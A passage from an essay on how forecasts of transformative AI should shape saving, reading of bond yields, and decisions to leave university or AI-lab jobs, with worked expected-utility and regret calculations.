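AI could also make savings more important. Suppose the person expects to earn wages of 50 in the second period, perhaps from part-time work. Without any AI risk they save 25, which leaves 75 for each period. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will do the work and those wages will vanish. The person then maximizes

ln(100 − s) + 0.8 × ln(50 + s) + 0.2 × ln(s)

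and the best saving is 10 + √600, or about 34.5. To compare the two fears fairly, the table gives the person the same expected wages in every case.

| What the person expects, with later wages of 50 | Best saving |
|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 25 |
| 20% chance that savings will not matter | 17 |
| 20% chance that wages vanish | 34.5 |
| 20% chance of each | 30 |

Two people who agree about how fast AI will improve can therefore change their saving in opposite directions. Someone who gives both outcomes a 20% chance saves more than if they had never heard of AI, because losing their wages would leave them with only their savings. To decide how much to save, a person needs both a forecast of when AGI will arrive and a view of what it would do to their income, the question that divided the economists in the survey of growth forecasts.

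Others on the LessWrong thread reasoned this way. One argued that if AI is going to create a permanent underclass, people who see it coming have a reason to avoid falling into it, and no reason to save less. In *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* (Varghese, 2026), a personal-finance editor likewise wrote that cheaper services matter less than what happens to people's pay and their biggest bills. In the economist Caleb Maresca's model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households that expect AI to replace their labor even save more now, to claim a larger share of the income AI will produce.

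### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that savings earn nothing. If savings doubled in value before retirement, the first table would not change, because under log utility the greater reward for saving exactly cancels the reduced need to save. In the second table, someone who expected wages of 50 would save 37.5 instead of 25, and a 20% chance of losing those wages would raise that to 41.

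Returns also depend on AI. Schrager's disappointing scenario combines ordinary wages with poor returns. Shares in AI companies might instead rise if wages vanish, so owning them would partly insure a worker against being replaced. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written almost entirely by AI agents under the direction of a Federal Reserve Board economist, many investors want this insurance, which makes the shares expensive. Buyers at those prices could lose a good deal if AI turns out to be less important.

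Public support reduces the need to save. If the government paid 20 to people whose wages had vanished, the best amount to save would fall from 34.5 to about 29. The average retiree in the United States receives $2,095 a month from Social Security, according to Tiarsmith. Schrager expects rapid growth to raise tax revenue and make such payments easier to afford, and a disappointing AI boom to make them harder to afford. Public support might therefore be least secure if people's investments had also done badly.

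People may live shorter or longer lives than the model assumes. If someone has a 10% chance of dying before retirement, the best amount to save without AI or later wages is 47, and a 20% chance that AI makes savings pointless lowers it to 42. But if medical advances made retirement 50% longer, the person would save 60 without the AI risk and 55 with it. An optimist who expects AI to cure cancer but not to make everything free therefore has a reason to save more.

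Saving for retirement and stopping can both be costly to undo. Americans who take money out of a 401(k) early usually pay a tax penalty. Those who stop paying in can start again later, but they do not get back the employer contributions and investment growth they missed.

The two possible mistakes do not cost everyone the same. A commentary published by Fox News called Musk's advice reckless for ordinary Americans, and a caption there noted that he has billions of dollars and can take the risk. The model misses this because log utility tells a billionaire and a shop assistant to save the same share of what they have. Suppose instead that a person needs 30 in each period just to get by, and that only spending above 30 counts in the formula. Only 40 of the 100 is then free to divide:

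s = 30 + 40 × q / (1 + q)

A 20% chance that savings will not matter now gives a saving of 48, and a 50% chance gives 43. For a billionaire, whose basic needs are a tiny fraction of their wealth, the saving rates are still 44% and 33%. So the same forecast has a much smaller effect on the plans of people with little to spare. Many people are in that position. In a Federal Reserve survey cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, fewer than half of American adults said they could cover a $2,000 expense from savings.

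### What interest rates would do

If millions of people shared Musk's or Soares's expectations and saved less, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to infer what financial markets expect from AI. They define transformative AI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction, and argue that expecting either would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

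Their starting point is a standard equation called the Ramsey rule, which with log utility is

r = ρ + g

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, and ρ measures how much less people value the future than the present. If ρ is 1%, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction enters through ρ, because people care less about money they may not live to spend. A 5% chance of extinction each year would add about five percentage points to the rate.

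Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, noting that the real interest rate on 30-year American government bonds was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. They also looked for evidence that people who expect to die early save less. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. There is much less evidence about threats to everyone. A few studies found that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but the three economists thought these studies had severe limitations.

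How clearly a belief in transformative AI would show up in interest rates depends on the term of the bond. Suppose all investors think there is a probability x that the money a bond pays out after T years will be worthless to them, because they will be dead or will already have everything they want. They will then pay only (1 − x) times the usual price, which raises the yearly interest rate by about

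−ln(1 − x) / T

| Chance of such an outcome before the bond pays out | Rise in 10-year rate | Rise in 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

If people widely believed that transformative AI was likely within ten years, that belief would clearly affect interest rates. Belief in a 20% chance within 30 years, which is enough to affect a retirement plan, would raise rates by only 0.7 percentage points, and rates move that much for many other reasons.

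In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. That is 1.15 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. If AI expectations explained the whole rise, the formula would give about a 29% chance of a transformative outcome. Halperin gave more ordinary explanations, such as central banks' efforts to bring down inflation and heavy borrowing by companies building data centers. He thought interest rates were evidence against growth of 10% or 30% any time soon, but could not easily show whether investors expected 5%. He said this before the mathematical results and the METR report of the autumn, which may have changed investors' expectations.

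### Bond yields around model releases

Many things affect interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates changed when investors received news about AI. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields on government bonds, the interest rates buyers earn on them, fell around these releases. They should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect explosive growth or extinction. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted for about six weeks after the release. It often began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

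Andrews and Farboodi then grouped the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier.

To test whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For all 30 releases, changes as extreme as the real ones arose about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 13% of the time with 30 trading days, which is too often to rule out chance. For the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, the figures were 0.7% and 4%. A second test, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another, gave weaker results. More than half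 of the release dates were in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. The pattern kept its direction when any three releases were removed, but for some sets of three it was no longer significant.

The fall is much harder to interpret. In a standard model like the one behind the Ramsey rule, it implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or else lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Thirty such releases would have cut expected growth by 1.5 points, most of the usual 2%, unless other news had offset them. It is hard to believe that investors became so gloomy while paying record prices for AI shares, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations.

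Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes Maresca's newer paper. If AGI replaces most workers, the gains may go mainly to people who own risky assets, while everyone else wants safe ones. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. His 2025 model produced higher rates because it made different assumptions about who benefits and what they do with their money.

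Another explanation is that faster growth would make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay by Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author, starts from official estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the American government would lose $572 billion in revenue, but its mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth should have the opposite effect, and the essay calculates that an extra 0.1 points of growth could lower yields by about 0.7 points. Yields fell by about an eighth of that over fifteen days around releases, which would require investors to raise their growth forecasts by little more than 0.01 points.

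*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up by Daniel Björkegren, finds that yields fell around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose around the release of open ones, which anybody can download. Investors may therefore care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is, although this result is also based on a small number of releases.

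People have drawn opposite conclusions from the main finding. In September 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* introduced the first version of the study with one word, "No". By 2026, Andrews and Farboodi were writing that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because bonds with no direct connection to AI moved when new models came out. Both readings are defensible. The movement suggests that investors pay attention to AI, but the bonds moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues would expect if investors were preparing for explosive growth or extinction.

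### Whether prices are an independent check

Chow and colleagues called interest rates the best outside-view evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, but treated their argument as only one model among several. One clear advantage of prices over surveys is that investors lose money if they are wrong. A person who expects AGI within five years should be able to explain why so few investors have acted on that belief.

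But investors have less reason to correct this mistake than to correct most others. Someone who bets that interest rates will rise gains nothing if AI causes extinction, and extra money is worth little to them in a world of abundance. They profit only if other investors come to agree with them while money still matters. Wealthier investors' opinions also affect the price more, and many large buyers of government bonds, such as central banks and pension funds, hold them for reasons unrelated to AI.

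Investors' opinions also partly depend on what everyone else has been reading. In February 2026 share prices fell after the research firm Citrini published an essay imagining that AI would wipe out office jobs by 2028. Halperin took the fall as a sign of how far ahead investors look. If the essay did cause the fall, someone who was alarmed by the essay and then more alarmed by the fall would be counting the same evidence twice.

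Market prices are therefore another forecast, made by people with money at stake, and how much weight they deserve depends on how well anyone can interpret them. Suppose a person gives a 20% chance to an AI future in which savings will not matter. If they think today's fairly ordinary interest rates would have a probability of 0.5 in that case and 0.9 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 0.56 and the 20% falls to about 12%. If they conclude from Maresca's newer model that ordinary rates are nearly as likely either way, say 0.8 against 0.9, it falls only to 18%. In the first version of the saving model, the best amount to save rises from 44 to 47 if the chance is 12%, and to 45 if it is 18%.

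## Changing studies or career because of an argument about AI

Leaving a degree or a profession is harder to undo than changing how much one saves each month. In August 2025 Forbes reported that students had left Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) because they thought AGI was coming soon. One of them, who feared that she might not live to graduate, took permanent leave from MIT and found work as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Another left Harvard for Redwood Research. Nikola Jurkovic, who had just finished his own degree at Harvard, told Forbes that if AI is going to automate someone's career by the end of the decade, every year at college takes a year away from a career that is already short.

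### Leaving and staying

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after leaving OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he decided to leave the industry.

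Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that he was joining METR. He thought even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, but he was pessimistic about the political will for restraint while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening. He wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

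Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. According to PC Gamer, he said he would move back to Britain and become "invisible for a period of time". PC Gamer also reported that three other people who had recently left Anthropic seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry.

In October Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies. He acknowledged that they had real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thought that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. Bengio has an interest in the outcome. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and he told his readers that it needed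 people like them.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shares much of Coxon's view but has stayed at the company. He puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Coxon wrote in his post, which Mathrubhumi quotes, that people at Anthropic understand what is at stake but usually reason that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves.

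Hubinger, Benton and Coxon broadly agree about the danger, so a better forecast of when AGI will arrive would probably not lead them to the same choice. They differ more over what a safety researcher achieves inside a company. If Hubinger's replacement would be less careful, his leaving could make things worse. But if Bengio is right that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, staying may achieve less than working elsewhere. A researcher deciding whether to stay would learn more by finding out how often the company's safety team has delayed or changed a release than by reading another forecast.

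These moves are too recent for anyone to know whether they made AI safer. Coxon's post got more than 150 million views within two days, and politicians in the United States and Britain responded almost immediately. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not answered the most essential question of what people were supposed to do about it.

### Arguments that one cannot refute

Many people who read Coxon's post could not say what was wrong with the case for extinction by 2030. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, explained why being unable to refute an argument might not be a good enough reason to believe it. The essay begins with a friend in business who complained that he could not find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought anyone who hears a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however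 inconvenient.

Alexander thought most people were wise not to do this. When he was younger, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and found it completely convincing. Then he read the rebuttals, which were just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which were convincing too. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other eccentric historians, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky and all contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, so finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was true. In that case the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is 1, and he should keep his earlier beliefs.

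Alexander still trusted his own reasoning on most subjects, but not when judging carefully built arguments in fields he knew little about. He was also glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments, because they are the ones who notice when something everybody believes is wrong, even though they are more likely to become cranks or extremists.

Persuasive arguments have become easier to produce since 2013. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. More effective fundraising does not make a cause any better. If anyone can now have a chatbot write an excellent case for leaving university, or for staying, readers will meet excellent cases for false claims more often, so each one should change their minds less than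 it would have before.

The number of views on Coxon's post is also a poor guide to whether he is right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post with earlier ones. Jan Leike's nearly identical warning, posted when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million views, and Sharma's had about a million. Public opinion had turned against data centers in the meantime, which may explain some of the difference. Lichtenberg also cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which shows that he meant what he wrote and rules out a marketing stunt, but he could still be mistaken.

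Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed giving such arguments limited weight. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), sequence thinking means making a decision with a single model. A person breaks the question into parts, makes a best guess about each, and acts on what the guesses together imply. Cluster thinking means considering the decision from several perspectives, working out what each implies, and giving more weight to the more robust ones. A perspective is robust if it would probably stay the same after the person learned more.

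Suppose a medical student estimates that a career in AI safety would have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that chance is worth 8,000 lives, far more than a doctor can hope to save, so a sequence thinker would leave medical school. But the student can't tell whether the chance is one in a million or one in a trillion, and at one in a trillion the career is worth less than a hundredth of a life. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one point in favor of leaving and weigh it against other considerations, such as how past students fared after dropping out, what people who know the student advise, and whether the student is any good at the research. In Karnofsky's version of cluster thinking, a very uncertain argument that one option is 100,000 times better carries no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is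 ten times better.

Karnofsky had several reasons for limiting the weight of uncertain arguments. A long chain of reasoning fails if one estimate is badly wrong or if the person has overlooked a condition, and these errors usually make unusual plans look better than they are. He also imagined someone who knows they are drunk and has thought of a clever reason to jump from a height. They should refuse to let any such argument decide the matter rather than try to correct it for the effects of alcohol, since they would be using the same impaired judgment. Few people choosing a career are experts on AI, so they may have a similar problem when they judge arguments about it.

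He also thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and lets other people see and criticize the assumptions. He had dismissed several ideas that he later considered extremely important, including some about global catastrophes, because he had not realized how much work had gone into them. When someone sees no flaw in an argument but will not give it much weight, he suggested offering evidence that makes the conclusion less uncertain, rather than demonstrating again that the logic is valid.

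Some of that evidence now exists for AI. In 2014 a student who worried about AI had little to go on except arguments. By December 2026 AI had solved two Millennium Prize problems and broken into a network that its designers had tried to secure. It is now well established that AI is becoming very capable very quickly. The later steps, from capable AI to mass unemployment or extinction, still depend mostly on argument, and a decision to leave medical school would usually rest on those steps.

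### Expecting to change one's mind

Waiting for more evidence can be inconsistent, even if it sounds cautious. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people who become much more worried each time they try a new AI model, though they expected the model to be good. By conservation of expected evidence, they should have been worried already.

His example uses GPT-6, which was years away at the time. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be frighteningly clever. If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Their present estimate should then be

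0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But the model does not exist yet and catastrophe feels remote, so the same person might say 10% today. Even if they thought it through, they might guess that a frighteningly clever GPT-6 would raise their estimate only to 20%, which gives an overall estimate of 18%. When the model arrives, their estimate is 50%. Someone could make money from this mistake. A person who expects to be at 20% would agree now that, when the model arrives, they will sell a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens for $30, but by then they think it is worth $50.

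Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. In an earlier report, he put the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 at 65%, and the risk of catastrophe by then at 5%. These figures implied that if he ever stood in front of such a machine, he would be about 92% confident that everything would turn out fine. He realized that he would be far more frightened than that, and that 5% was too low.

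The same test works for a career. A law student might give a 20% chance that AI will do most of a junior lawyer's work within five years. The student also sees a 60% chance that AI will be shown handling a whole case file competently within a year, and would raise the 20% to 60% if that happened and lower it to 10% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, those two estimates average 40%, so either the student should believe 40% today or they are wrong about what the demonstration would prove.

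People can sometimes reasonably expect to become more worried. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the researcher Katja Grace, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The person will therefore probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. Expecting this small rise is consistent with their current estimate, but a jump to 50% would need some other explanation.

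A person also has to decide whether to trust their future reaction. Someone afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they should not judge flying to be more dangerous now because of that. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI because his future self will have seen more. The law student has good reason to trust their reaction to a competent case file, because the file would be direct evidence about the work. They have less reason to trust fear brought on by a viral post, which is more like fear on a plane.

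Bengio writes that for a long time he played down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe he could go on with the work he loved. He changed his mind only when ChatGPT came out, and now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and others had listened earlier. Distrusting clever arguments would have protected him from Velikovsky, but it would also have given him an excuse to ignore a warning he now thinks was right. Anyone who finds an argument unconvincing should check whether accepting it would mean giving up something they love.

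Carlsmith's rule applies to beliefs, so someone who follows it can still delay acting. The law student who moves from 20% to 40% today may reasonably stay enrolled for another year if the evidence will arrive by then and they lose little by waiting. Waiting is a mistake when the evidence will come too late to use. For example, someone who retrains only after AI has taken over their profession may find that it has also taken over the one they retrained for.

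### Acting on a flawed model

Titotal, the physicist who found that small changes to the *AI 2027* timeline model could move its dates by years, objected most to people basing life decisions on it. Later changes in the forecasts support that objection. Kokotajlo's forecast moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A student who left college because of the original scenario and reconsidered with each of the team's updates would have had reason to return and then to leave again within about a year.

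The usual reply is that declining to act also relies on a forecast. A student who ignores every AI forecast and spends four years on an accounting degree is assuming that employers will want new accountants in 2030, though nobody has written that assumption down as a model or checked it for errors. A bad model's conclusion may still be true, so a student who rejects the model is left with whatever they believed before, which for most people in late 2026 should include some chance of drastic change.

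The reply is right, but the two bets are still not equally good. Millions of graduates have taken the ordinary route, and their earnings are recorded. That evidence is weaker than it looks because none of them competed with AI that could do much of a graduate's work. The case for leaving college depends on a few people's estimates of quantities that nobody has measured. A student who distrusts both kinds of evidence has a reason not to rely heavily on either.

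Titotal's own results support that middle course. They range from one year to never, depending on the curve, so they aren't a good reason either to drop out this term or to assume that the next ten years will look like the last ten. Such a wide range is a reason to prefer choices that would turn out tolerably well whichever result is right.

### From a forecast to a decision

A person can work through such a choice in five steps:

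1. List the options, including those between leaving and staying.
2. For each pair of options, ask what would have to be true about AI for one to become better than the other.
3. Estimate how bad each option would be if the forecast behind it turned out wrong.
4. Where the costs are close, prefer the option that is easier to undo.
5. Write down what to watch for and when to decide again.

The first step matters because people often present these decisions as a choice between two extremes. Employees at AI companies have options besides resigning or keeping quiet. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Students can take leave, switch courses, finish early or do research in the summer.

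The second step often shows that the forecast is irrelevant to the decision. A nursing student who would choose nursing whether AGI came in 2028 or 2050 doesn't need to settle when it will come. Neither does a programmer who would take a job at METR in either case because the work is interesting.

For the third step, Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that governments should prepare for AGI soon because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If AGI arrives early and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, a country that prepared early has merely trained experts and built testing centers sooner than it had to. Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing case, which is that preparation uses money and attention that could go to problems people already have. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count what was never done. People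 could also use the argument to justify almost any precaution, since a possible catastrophe will outweigh any drawback.

Both points apply to individuals. Someone who leaves a degree to prepare for AGI can picture the disaster they hope to help prevent more easily than the career they would otherwise have had. Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for actions that are useful in many possible futures. For a student, these might include learning to use AI well, saving some money and keeping in touch with people in more than one field.

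Language models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review, and researchers directed, checked and revised it. This matters little for an argument about costs that readers can check for themselves, but it is a reason not to accept the review's judgments merely because RAND published them.

Sarma and colleagues also propose triggers, events that should make planners reconsider. Two of their examples are AI that completes multi-week software projects on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. By late 2026 people could already argue about whether the first had happened. Models could often do very large programming jobs if the results were easy to check, but they were much less reliable at ordinary office work. A good personal trigger leaves less room for argument. Instead of "AI gets much better at law", a student could choose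 "fewer than half of last year's graduates from my course have found legal work by October", which they can look up.

The evidence that prompts someone to act should match their reason for acting. Sarma and colleagues think that safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can respond to what happens to jobs and wages. A student worried about income should therefore watch hiring in their field, and one who wants to work on AI safety should watch what the models can do. But preparation has to begin before that evidence arrives. A government that starts designing unemployment insurance after the layoffs will be too late, as will a student who first asks about the rules for taking leave when a job offer is about to expire.

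The review warns against responding automatically to such indicators. AI has passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and their importance was usually disputed at the time. The sensible use of a trigger is to force a fresh decision on a date chosen in advance. This guards against both quitting after an alarming week and repeatedly finding reasons to put off the decision.

### A student with two years left

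Suppose a student has two years of a degree left and a job offer from an AI company. The main uncertainty is whether, within five years, AI will do most of the work for which the degree would qualify them. They can finish the degree, leave for good, or take a year's leave to do the job and then decide. They score each mistake by how much they would regret it:

| Choice | If AI takes over the work | If it does not |
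|---|---|---|
| Finish the degree | 40 | 0 |
| Leave for good | 0 | 80 |
| Take a year's leave, then return | 40 | 10 |

These numbers are only illustrative. Leaving permanently scores 80 if AI does not take over, because this student thinks that lacking a degree would hurt them for decades. Finishing the degree scores 40 if AI does take over, because they would have missed two years of pay and experience while the work still existed.

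Let p be the probability that AI takes over the work. Without the option of a year's leave, the student should leave when the expected regret of finishing is greater than that of leaving:

40 × p > 80 × (1 − p), so p > 67%

A year's leave helps only if the student learns something during it. Suppose they choose a trigger that has an 80% chance of occurring within the year if AI is going to take over, and a 20% chance if it is not. They will leave for good if it occurs and return if it doesn't. If AI is going to take over, they make the wrong decision 20% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.2 × 40 = 8. If it is not, they return 80% of the time and mistakenly leave 20% of the time, which gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 24. The expected regret of taking leave is therefore

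8 × p + 24 × (1 − p)

This is lower than the regret of finishing when p is above 43%, and lower than the regret of leaving for good when p is below about 88%. The table repeats the calculation for triggers of different quality.

| Chance that the trigger points the right way | Finish if p is below | Take a year's leave if p is between | Leave for good if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 32% and 94% | 94% |
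| 80% | 43% | 43% and 88% | 88% |
| 60% | 61% | 61% and 72% | 72% |
| 50% | 67% | never | 67% |

With a trigger no better than a coin toss, a year's leave is never the best choice, even though the student can undo it. The leave delays their studies, and they know no more at the end. With a good trigger, leave is the best choice across a wide range of beliefs. Two people who disagree strongly about AI, one putting p at 45% and the other at 85%, should then both take the leave.

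Published forecasts also differ widely. The economists in the 2025–26 growth survey gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance. In November 2026 the *AI 2027* team gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. With the 80% trigger, a student who used 14% or 35% as p would finish the degree, and one who used 65% would take leave. None would drop out for good. The team's figures would be higher over five years, but employers need time to adopt capable AI, which lowers the chance that it will have taken over the work by then.

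The student's alternatives can matter as much as the forecast, so two students who agree on the forecast may choose differently. Suppose the job is in AI safety, and the student believes their work would count most in the next two years if AGI is near. They might then score finishing at 160 instead of 40 if AI takes over. With the 80% trigger, a year's leave becomes best when p is above 16%, and leaving for good when p is above 64%. A student who has no job offer and would spend the time at home reading about AI might score finishing at only 5, and should stay enrolled unless p is above 86%.

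The decision also depends on whether the university would take the student back. If there is only an even chance that it would, the threshold above which a year's leave is the best choice rises from 43% to 59%. The student can ask the registrar about readmission, which is much easier than working out when AGI will arrive.
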